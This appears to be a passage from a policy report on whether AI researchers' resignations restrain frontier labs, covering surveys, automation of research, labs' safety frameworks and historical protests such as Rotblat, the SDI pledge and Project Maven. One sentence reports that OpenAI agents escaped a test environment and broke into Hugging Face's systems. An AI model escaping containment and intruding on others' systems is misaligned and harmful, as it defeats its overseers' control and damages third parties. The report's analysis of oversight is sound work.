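### What researchers say they would do

Surveys can suggest how many people object to something, though most have sampled the wider field rather than the labs' own staff. In fall 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but far fewer objected to work on military logistics. Many of the opponents said they would refuse such work if their employer took it on, and fewer said they would resign or threaten to.

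A 2020 survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found less resistance. About three-quarters of 160 AI professionals at American companies felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects. The two results are compatible because this survey asked about defense work in general, while the first asked about weapons that kill without human control. A lab might therefore lose hardly anyone over a logistics contract but many people over a weapons contract. "Any lawful use" terms make it hard for staff to know which kind of contract their lab has signed.

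Many AI researchers worry about AI. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in top AI venues. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most of that group presumably kept working in AI, so worry alone is a poor predictor of who will quit.

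In a 2019 survey, the think tank Doteveryone asked 1,010 British technology workers about their past behavior, which is more informative than a promise. Twenty-eight percent had seen their employer make decisions about a technology that they thought could harm people or society, and nearly one in five of those workers said they had left the company as a result. If researchers at a frontier lab behaved the same way, the lab would lose almost 20 people over a decision that troubled 100 of them, close to the 25 in the earlier example with a better rival. But the British workers could choose among thousands of employers, and people may remember a resignation as more principled than it was.

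None of these surveys asked frontier lab staff whether they would leave if every rival behaved the same way. The mix of people at the labs has also changed. 新智元 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned staff that more and more recruits come for the money rather than the mission. If that is right, objections may be strongest among early employees, many of whom are also rich enough to leave.

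### How scarce the researchers are

Few people can train a frontier model, and they live close together. Zeki counted 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, a small workforce by the standards of most industries, and only some of them have led a large training run. In 2025 SignalFire found that more than 65 percent of AI engineers were in the San Francisco and New York areas. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* found in September 2026 that the United States and China were extending their lead in producing and attracting top researchers.

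A lab can probably replace an ordinary software engineer quickly, however. SignalFire's 2026 report found more experienced candidates for each technology job than at any time in the past decade. But pay for the most senior engineers is now comparable to directors' pay or higher, and the person who knows why the last training run failed may have no substitute.

Economists have measured how much colleagues and employers depend on particular people by studying sudden deaths, which, unlike resignations, are unrelated to how well the organization is doing. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang followed the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly. The coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. That is a modest loss per coauthor, but a star at a frontier lab may work with a hundred people, so a similar effect there could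 add up to a large loss. Simon Jäger and Jörg Heining found that German firms raised the pay of surviving coworkers after a sudden death, which suggests that the firms had trouble finding equally good replacements outside.

Star researchers seem able to influence more than their own pay. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had publicly criticized. OpenAI also came to support an auditing bill in California and a transparency bill in Illinois, and its researchers claim some of the credit. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first if they want to keep top researchers.

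OpenAI said it took its positions because its technology was advancing so fast, and people close to the labs said executives were also responding to safety incidents and public hostility. Curi does not report that anyone threatened to quit over these decisions. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, so it evidently thought it could do without them.

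### How much of the research AI now does

Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Campbell (2026) reported the August figure in September, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised the research, so the company could not simply have dismissed a quarter of its researchers. But a lab where AI leads a quarter of the research needs fewer people to keep a project going after someone resigns.

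In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* stated that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remained far behind them in choosing goals. The gap was narrowing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

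Day-to-day research is largely a series of decisions about what to do next, so if the trend continues, AI could take over much of the judgment that makes an experienced researcher hard to replace. But leading researchers may keep their advantage longer in deciding which problems a lab should work on, which is probably harder than choosing the next step in an existing project.

It is harder to say how much faster the labs are progressing as a result. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). According to Globaia, the nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, estimated in November that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR cautioned that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. In its review of an earlier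 Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging such speedups.

How much a resignation hurts a lab also depends on whether researchers or computing power mainly limit its progress. Anthropic estimated that its staff's productivity gain would have to be about ten times larger to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as roughly a fortyfold speedup of research work, and guesses that fivefold would be enough to double progress.

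These two guesses give a rough idea of how much progress a lab loses when people leave. Suppose progress follows a simple power law through each of these points, and resignations slow all research work by a tenth. Progress then slows by about 4 percent (two weeks in a year) on Redwood's guess and about 2 percent (one week) on Anthropic's. A lab racing a close rival might care about a two-week delay, but it would probably not give up a large contract to avoid one.

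### Whether automation will end the threat

A threat to quit works only if leaving would create a problem the lab cannot solve another way. If AI can do more of the work each month, the lab can replace people with computing power. According to one forecast from early 2026, safety researchers would remain scarce for only another 12 to 18 months.

In the earlier example, a lab gave up a $20 million contract because it expected to lose 25 engineers who would each cost $1 million to replace. If AI cuts the replacement cost below $800,000 each, the lab keeps the contract, even though just as many people are ready to leave. A more careful rival can restore the leverage staff lost when employers' terms converged, but not if their employer no longer needs them.

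Some people reply that safety staff never had this leverage. They say labs fund safety research mainly to please the star researchers who build the models, and that investors do not care about the results. If so, automating safety research would change little, because the threat of quitting always depended on the stars. The remark by OpenAI's investor fits this view, and so does the fact that OpenAI kept releasing models after losing nearly half of its AGI safety staff. Others flatly reject this view, pointing out that safety researchers can do more than withhold their labor, such as warn the public.

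A related reply is that AI will automate the star researchers last. If so, the threat to quit will last as long as the stars share their colleagues' concerns, and by the time AI can replace them, it will be too late for anyone's resignation to matter. But Claude is getting better at choosing the next step, which suggests that judgment won't stay out of AI's reach for long. Still, partial automation could make the remaining people more valuable for a time. According to SignalFire's 2026 report, the bottleneck in software has moved from writing code to reviewing it, which favors senior engineers over junior ones. A researcher who directs fifty AI agents and is the only person who can spot their mistakes would be harder to replace than one who wrote code alone.

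Automation probably reduces the number of people whose threats to quit matter before it ends the threat entirely. That would make quitting a less reliable check even if all the labs behaved differently, because a lab's five most important researchers are less likely than a hundred engineers to include a committed objector.

### Whether a worried researcher should stay

Safety-minded people also disagree about whether one more resignation does any good. Those who favor staying argue that a single departure changes almost nothing at a lab except its attitude to risk, because the replacement will probably be slightly less able and much less worried. They also argue that if many worried people had left earlier, labs would now disclose fewer incidents, admit fewer problems and be less open to a pause. The commenter who counted seven departures from OpenAI similarly feared that the people who could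 raise concerns "when things really heat up" were gone.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom are seriously worried about the risks of AI. Twenty of the 200 resign, each job stays empty for six months, and the lab fills all 20 with people who are not worried. The lab has lost ten researcher-years of work, or 1 percent of a year's total, but 10 percent of its worried staff. People who favor staying consider this a very bad trade. They add that safety research requires hands-on work with the most capable models, which is hard to do anywhere else.

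Those who favor leaving reply that someone who quits can spend the same effort opposing the lab from outside. They cite Kokotajlo, who they say did more good that way than he could have done by staying. They also doubt that the replacement will be nearly as good, because the lab chose the person who left over the next candidate and its high salaries suggest that it is short of talent. In their view, safety researchers still contribute to the AI race. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it helped turn language models into popular products.

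They also doubt that insiders keep their influence. Labs reserve their most sensitive information for senior people, and an employee who raises the alarm once may not get a second chance. Staying can also change an employee's judgment. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the majority's opinion and people's own incentives shape what seems reasonable inside a lab. He thought he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI, but regretted not leaving sooner.

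The two sides disagree partly about measurable facts. Departing researchers and their replacements could answer the same questions about risk in an anonymous survey. If the replacements were just as worried, the main argument for staying would fail. A lab could also compare teams that lost someone for unrelated reasons, such as illness or a refused visa, with similar teams that lost no one. The longer these departures delayed work, the stronger the case for withdrawing labor would be. To find out whether worried staff influence decisions, an outside auditor could check whether teams that lost them went on to skip more safety tests or report fewer incidents.

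The labs hold most of the information about departures and have little reason to publish it. Outsiders could more easily trace what people do after they leave. If most of them say nothing in public and take similar jobs at rival labs, few can claim Kokotajlo's reason for leaving. Each resignation would then restrain the old employer only by slowing its work, perhaps by a week or two unless the person was a star.

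## How alike the labs' safety commitments have become

Researchers can most easily judge whether a rival has better safety practices by comparing the labs' published promises. Since 2023 these promises have come to cover much the same subjects, though the details still differ. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the best-known strict promise, which was to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind.

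### Shared promises from Seoul to Washington

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first safety framework, a set of rules for how a lab will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including those three labs, Meta and xAI. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to name the levels of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those levels. But the companies chose the levels themselves, so two labs could both keep this promise and still stop development at very different levels of risk.

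Competition for staff may have helped spread such practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. "Almost without fail," he writes, other companies became much more interested in that practice once a few candidates had mentioned it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". This is rare testimony that researchers' outside options can change a lab's conduct as well as its pay, but it reflects well on his own company, and he doesn't name the practices or the rivals.

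Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but worries that candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic will cite practices they care little about, which would mislead the other companies. He also considers Anthropic's standards far too low, so a race to match them would achieve little. Once rivals copy a practice, it no longer gives anyone a reason to choose Anthropic.

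The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated September 29, 2026, is a newer set of common terms. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, "super intelligence" here just means AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord, though later statements list xAI's parent company, SpaceX. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, and is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed on deadlines only in December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

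- **December 31, 2026:** Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- **January 31, 2027:** Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies set no date for the auditors to finish. Because the minimum standards are internal, they may also vary between companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

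The accord probably changes little at Anthropic, which already invites outside reviews, and may change more at companies that had fewer safety measures in place. If so, it makes the labs more alike by raising the lowest standards. Objectors lose no leverage as a result, because nobody at a lab with higher standards was threatening to leave for one with lower standards.

The labs have also become more alike in letting the US government test their models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to this in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024. But the government has kept its newer framework for reviewing frontier models confidential. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy about this,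 and in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy advocates asked the president to publish the framework. Most employees can't tell whether a common standard improves on their own lab's practice if they aren't allowed to read it.

### What the frameworks require

The table compares five labs' frameworks. Anthropic's entry describes the version in force since July 2026. The other four entries describe versions from 2025, which the companies may have since changed.

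| Lab | What triggers a halt | Who decides | Can a rival's conduct loosen the rule? | Outside review | Staff who object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Inadequate safeguards, but only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are demonstrably safe | Chief executive and a designated officer, sometimes also the board and a trust | Yes | Required in some cases | Anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation |
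| OpenAI | "Critical" capability without adequate safeguards | Company leaders, whom the board can overrule | Yes, with public notice | When the company thinks it warranted | Internal channel for concerns |
| Google DeepMind | A dangerous capability without an adequate case for safe release | Internal governance bodies | Yes | Optional | No specific provision |
| Meta | "Critical" risk that it cannot reduce | Senior leaders | Indirectly | Outside experts advise | No specific provision |
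| xAI | No fixed point for halting training, but tests before release | Company staff responsible for each risk | No explicit clause | Optional | May report imminent dangers to government agencies |

All five companies leave the final decision to their own executives or boards. A lab whose framework has no specific provision for objectors may have one elsewhere, and California law also protects some reports about safety.

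The labs' commitments still differ enough, at least on halting development and handling staff objections, to give a researcher a reason to move. OpenAI's and Meta's 2025 frameworks contain firmer rules than Anthropic's on halting development at the highest level of danger, even though Anthropic is widely seen as the careful lab. Anthropic's policy is much more detailed on how staff can object. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company promises to investigate reports that it has broken the policy, give the board quarterly updates on them, and protect the people who make them. It also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop anyone from raising safety concerns. A researcher who wants a written promise to halt might therefore prefer OpenAI, while one who expects to have to complain might prefer Anthropic.

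However, Anthropic now promises its employees slightly less access to its *risk reports*, which assess the dangers of its models and come out every three to six months. It used to share the full text with all staff who had regular clearance. Since July 2026 it has promised only that at least 200 employees will see the full text, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. The rest see a version with minimal redactions. If the redactions hide a risk, fewer employees can object to it, as with classified projects.

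### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. The company wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the safeguards (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the subsequent rewrite as the policy's most significant update yet.

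Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite on February 24. It argued mainly that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one lab paused while the others carried on, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The company now separates measures it expects to take regardless of what its rivals do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

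Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a *highly capable* model, meaning roughly one that could replace the company's entire research staff or whose help has doubled the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level is managing the risk well, and it must do at least as well as they do before continuing development. In a third situation, where a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises only to make a significant effort to match it.

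Neither promise to delay would apply in a close race among labs that doubt one another's safeguards, which describes late 2026 fairly well. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier labs were rarely more than a few months apart, so it would be hard to show that no competitor was close behind. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring its models well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The new rules therefore require a lab to halt when it would lose little by stopping, or when every other lab has already become careful, but require much less in the situation that worries researchers most.

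Critics objected that Anthropic had encouraged people to rely on the old promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had said the policy bound the company "to a mast", like Ulysses, and had told him to hold the company to it. If some of those employees had turned down other jobs because of the promise, they could not get those offers back after the company changed the policy. People will presumably trust a lab's next promise less.

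Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay in his newsletter, that Anthropic has basically given up on hard limits and will now release a model whenever it finds its own arguments reasonable. He credits the company for admitting this, which he considers better than silently breaking the old commitments or rewriting them just before a release.

Anthropic's argument is stronger against a long pause by one lab than against a short one, because a long pause could drive away staff and customers without making the world much safer. In November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment. He called this delay "very substantial" in such a close race (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new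 essay*). The company evidently thought it could bear a delay of that length. But its old promise might have required a pause with no end date, and nobody knows how much that would have hurt the company.

When the promise was a firm rule, a researcher could point out that the company was about to break its word, and colleagues with different views about AI could agree on whether that was true. Now that a delay is voluntary, the researcher has to persuade managers that it would be wise, which is much harder.

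### Similar words, different conduct

Meta, xAI and Google all signed the same safety commitments at Seoul. Meta published its framework in time for the Paris summit, while xAI had only a draft by then and did not finish it until August 2025. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but published the safety report some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the commitments, and Google replied that it was honoring them.

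Labs that use the same danger threshold may also disagree about when they have crossed it. Anthropic judged in August 2026 that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for doubled progress, because of what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes that filing and notes that Anthropic had said the day before that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, but a lab that disliked the consequences could adopt the same definition and put off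 the announcement for months.

Safeguards can fail even when a lab means to keep them. Anthropic promises in its framework to maintain filters that block help with biological weapons. In August 2026 it disclosed that these filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). This looks bad for Anthropic, but outsiders know about it because the company publishes such reports. Another lab could have had a similar lapse and kept quiet, so an objector who moved to the lab with the fewest reported failures might be joining the one that looks for them least.

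A company's lobbying can also differ from its commitments. OpenAI agreed to hire an outside auditor under the accord and came to support an auditing bill in California. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, had accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in other states, including Massachusetts. A company may reasonably support one audit law and oppose another, so the accusation doesn't prove bad faith. Still, a voluntary audit is easier to abandon than one the law requires, so the difference would matter to a researcher who wanted lasting oversight.

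Labs sometimes do more than their frameworks require. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It is also trying a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei presented both steps as voluntary. They are better evidence of how the company behaves now than its framework is, but managers can end them without breaking a promise.

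### How matching clauses loosen every framework

Several labs' frameworks let them relax a rule if a rival behaves worse. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other labs adopted them. Meta counted a danger only if its model would "uniquely" make an attack possible, so Meta's model could fall below the threshold just because a rival's was equally dangerous.

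Each of these clauses is sensible for a single lab, because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. The clauses become a problem when every lab compares itself with the others.

Suppose three labs each promise never to release a model more than 10 percent riskier than the riskiest one already available, and they take turns releasing models at that limit. After each lab has released three, the latest model is about 2.4 times (1.1⁹) as risky as the one they started from, though no lab has broken its promise. A fixed limit on risk would have stopped the first lab to reach it.

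Matching clauses also make moving to a rival less useful when a lab drops a safeguard. If rivals' frameworks let them drop it too, the alternatives may get worse within months, and managers at every lab can truthfully say they are following their own rules. Employees who object then have no better lab to join and cannot complain of a broken promise. Labs converged in a similar way when most of them accepted the Pentagon's military terms, although Anthropic refused.

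Anthropic has set up a partial check on this. If it justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that rivals pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. The company must also publish what it knows about rivals' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation. Employees might find this useful because the company has to put its argument in writing, and they can then dispute it.

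Conditional promises can raise standards too. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks the labs' practices, argues that some measures are burdensome and ineffective for one lab alone but worthwhile if every frontier lab adopts them, so a lab should promise to adopt them if assured that the others will, and explain how the others could provide that assurance. Anthropic has made such a conditional promise but concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions apply. Without a way to check, each lab can wait indefinitely for proof that the others are acting. Outside auditors might supply that proof if they could compare labs and publish their findings. The tools for slowing development that lab employees called for in July would face the same verification problem.

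### Employers that still differ

Researchers who find all the large labs unacceptable can still choose among several kinds of employer, each with its own drawbacks.

Newer labs offer the work closest to what a frontier researcher already does. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, has said it will not sell a product until it has built a safe superintelligence, hoping to avoid commercial pressure. By 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, a large sum for a start-up but far less than the largest labs spend on computing power. It publishes very little, so recruits have to take much of its conduct on trust. Shares in a new lab may become worthless. A new lab also has little influence on the larger labs unless it becomes a serious competitor, which would expose it to the pressures its founders wanted to escape.

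Government institutes have more access to the large labs' models than most outsiders. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test frontier models before release, but neither can block a release. The British institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 (roughly $190,000), which is generous for a civil servant and close to the salary of the $200,000 job outside AI in the earlier invented example. US federal agencies generally hire only citizens, so many researchers at the American labs could not take permanent posts there. Someone who left a lab over military contracts may also not want to work for a government that signs them.

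Nonprofits such as METR can criticize labs publicly, but their access depends on what the labs agree to show them. For its review of the August risk report, METR received a private version and extensive unpublished data. In return, Anthropic could redact nonpublic information, though METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Amodei says Anthropic has also begun working with *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with access much like an employee's. Such a role gives a former lab researcher a way to keep studying frontier models without building them.

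Anthropic's policy bars anyone with a financial interest in the company from reviewing its risk reports, along with anyone who has a relative, romantic partner or housemate on its staff. A former employee who still holds Anthropic shares would have to sell them before reviewing a report.

Universities offer the most freedom to publish and, for tenured professors, unusually secure jobs. They mainly lack computing power. A single frontier training run can cost more than a large department spends in a year, so academics mostly study smaller models or those the labs make available. They also earn much less than they would at a lab. They exert influence mainly by teaching, publishing and advising governments, which may take years to affect what a lab does.

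Start-ups that audit AI systems or sell safety tools may soon hire more people, because the six companies that signed the accord have since agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December. Like labs, these start-ups can pay staff partly in shares, and they need less computing power than companies that train their own models. But those that get most of their revenue from a few labs may be reluctant to publish harsh findings. Anthropic tries to avoid this in its external reviews by excluding teams whose income comes entirely from AI companies. A smaller auditor with one large lab as its main client would have to find other customers to qualify.

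## Refusals before 2020: weapons scientists and Google's Project Maven

In the twentieth century, scientists who objected to a weapons program usually had no better rival employer to join, because only their own government was running one. They could refuse the work and do something else. In 2018, by contrast, Google employees campaigned against a Pentagon contract that several other companies wanted. Google let the contract lapse, but most of the campaigners never quit.

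### Rotblat leaves the bomb project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviets were then American allies, and thousands of them were dying every day fighting Germany. By the end of 1944 it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave.

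The intelligence chief at Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the bomb, then produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat easily refuted the accusations. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, so the official explanation was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

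The project tested a bomb the following July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. Rotblat's departure could hardly have prevented this. He was one physicist among thousands of staff, and he couldn't warn the public or ask colleagues to leave with him. Many colleagues had also joined because of the German threat. Some told him they stayed to see whether the theory worked, or because the bomb might save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others feared for their careers. Rotblat had more influence later, as a campaigner. He helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from many countries discuss nuclear weapons, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organization.

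### The pledge against Star Wars

Forty years later, thousands of American scientists jointly and publicly refused to work on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Ronald Reagan's program to develop defenses against nuclear missiles, which critics called Star Wars. In the spring of 1985, the program's science office began recruiting university researchers and soon received about 3,000 inquiries. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded by circulating pledges to refuse the money. The Cornell organizers reasoned that the program depended "crucially on the participation of individual scientists and engineers," as Physics Today reported that July.

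By mid-May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had pledged not to work on SDI research, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. That October the Christian Science Monitor, quoted in the University of Auckland's *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, reported that nearly 60 percent of the combined faculty of 20 top physics departments had signed the pledge. At Princeton, 42 of the 56 faculty and senior researchers in physics signed within the first few months, according to *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*.

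Professors gave up fairly little by signing, because they could turn down SDI money and still have jobs, students and perhaps grants from someone else. Signing did carry some risk, because the Pentagon controlled 73 percent of federal research and development by one estimate, and a senior defense official had told senators that he didn't want its money going to outspoken critics. The choice was harder for staff at government and industrial laboratories, who seldom controlled where their funding came from. For some of them, a pledge would have amounted to a promise to resign. They instead circulated a letter to Congress that expressed doubts about SDI but didn't commit them to refuse anything.

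The SDI office thought it could manage without the signers. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to its director, replied that they were a small percentage of the country's technical and engineering staff, and that very little SDI research was basic research of the kind professors do. Peter Hagelstein, the architect of the X-ray laser that helped inspire SDI, resigned from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, according to The Scientist's *So They Say*. Livermore continued its X-ray laser research.

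But the signers also wrote in the pledge, which the American Physical Society (APS) reproduces, that they hoped "to persuade the public and Congress" not to support the program. APS's *Interface with the Public* points out that scientists who only wanted to refuse the money could have done so silently.

Congress gave SDI $3.5 billion for 1987, more than the year before but less than the $4.8 billion the administration had requested, and it also cut the next year's request. Scribner, writing at the time, attributed the cuts to the program's declining technical credibility and to anger over the administration's reinterpretation of a 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. The pledge may well have damaged SDI's credibility, but so did several expert studies, and their effects are hard to separate. The program continued until 1993, when the Clinton administration renamed it and refocused it on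 defense against shorter-range missiles. If the pledge slowed SDI, it probably did so by helping to persuade legislators, since there is little sign that the program ran short of scientists.

### Officials who resign in protest

Senior government officials can draw attention to a policy by resigning over it, but in the United States they seldom do. For their 1975 book *Resignation in Protest*, Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied twentieth-century resignations and traced the officials' later careers. Of the American officials who resigned, 8.7 percent criticized the government publicly, compared with 53.8 percent in Britain, according to Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*.

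| Later career | Resigned in protest | Resigned quietly |
|---|---|---|
| United States: regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 20% |
| United States: returned to government at all | 11.8% | 35.8% |
| Britain: regained an equal or higher post | 45.2% | 41.7% |

British ministers who resign usually keep their seats in Parliament, so they still have a job and a place to explain their objections. American cabinet members lose both when they resign, which gives them a much worse outside option in the bargaining model. Weisband and Franck wanted to change this by amending the Constitution so that members of Congress would fill the cabinet and keep their seats.

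Shapiro doubted that the figures proved much. An official who never returned to government might have been punished for protesting, but might also have lost interest in public office or belonged to a party that lost the next election. He also thought quiet resignations could achieve a lot. Thomas Jefferson left George Washington's cabinet in 1793 without attacking the president, then led the opposition party to power.

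The best-known protest resignations in the book are those of Elliot Richardson and William Ruckelshaus, the two most senior officials in the Justice Department. In October 1973 they left rather than carry out President Richard Nixon's order to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Robert Bork, the next in line, fired Cox the same evening. Richardson and Ruckelshaus had urged Bork to stay so that someone would be left to run the department. Nixon got the firing he had ordered, but Shapiro credits the resignations with helping to force him to hand over the White House tapes and accept a new special prosecutor.

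Protest resignations have continued. *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, by the watchdog group CREW, lists 72 officials who left publicly during Donald Trump's second term after being asked to do something they considered illegal or contrary to their oath. CREW did not calculate what share of all resignations these were, so its count can't show whether such protests have become more common.

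### What Google built for Project Maven

Military drones collect far more video than analysts can watch. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to have software find vehicles, people and other objects in the footage. The system was meant to recognize up to 38 categories of object and could help analysts follow individuals as they came and went. In March 2018, Conger and Cameron revealed in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* that Google was taking part. The company told them it was supplying TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, for use on unclassified images. It said the system flagged images for a person to review and was "for non-offensive uses only." Many employees were unconvinced, because an analyst who used the software to find a vehicle might pass its location to someone who would attack it.

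Google had won the work in September 2017 through another contractor, ECS Federal, and neither side could announce it without the other's consent. Emails published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) are the best evidence of what the company hoped to gain. Aileen Black, a member of Google's defense sales team, described winning a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights" for a deal worth $25 million to $30 million in total. Google's share was $15 million over 18 months, but she expected the budget to reach $250 million a year as the program grew.

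The contract also helped Google pursue other business. The Pentagon was speeding up a security certification for Google's cloud service, which Black called "priceless." She linked Maven to the military's wider move to cloud computing. Its centerpiece was the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that the Maven contract was worth only $9 million.

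### How the protest grew

An organizer using the pseudonym Kim described the campaign to the writer Ben Tarnoff. In Kim's account, some employees objected as soon as Google signed the contract, and at least a dozen teams knew about it by January 2018. A group of objectors first took their concerns to Greene and to the company's ethics and personnel staff, who dismissed the concerns. The group then described the project on Google's internal social network, where thousands of colleagues could read about it.

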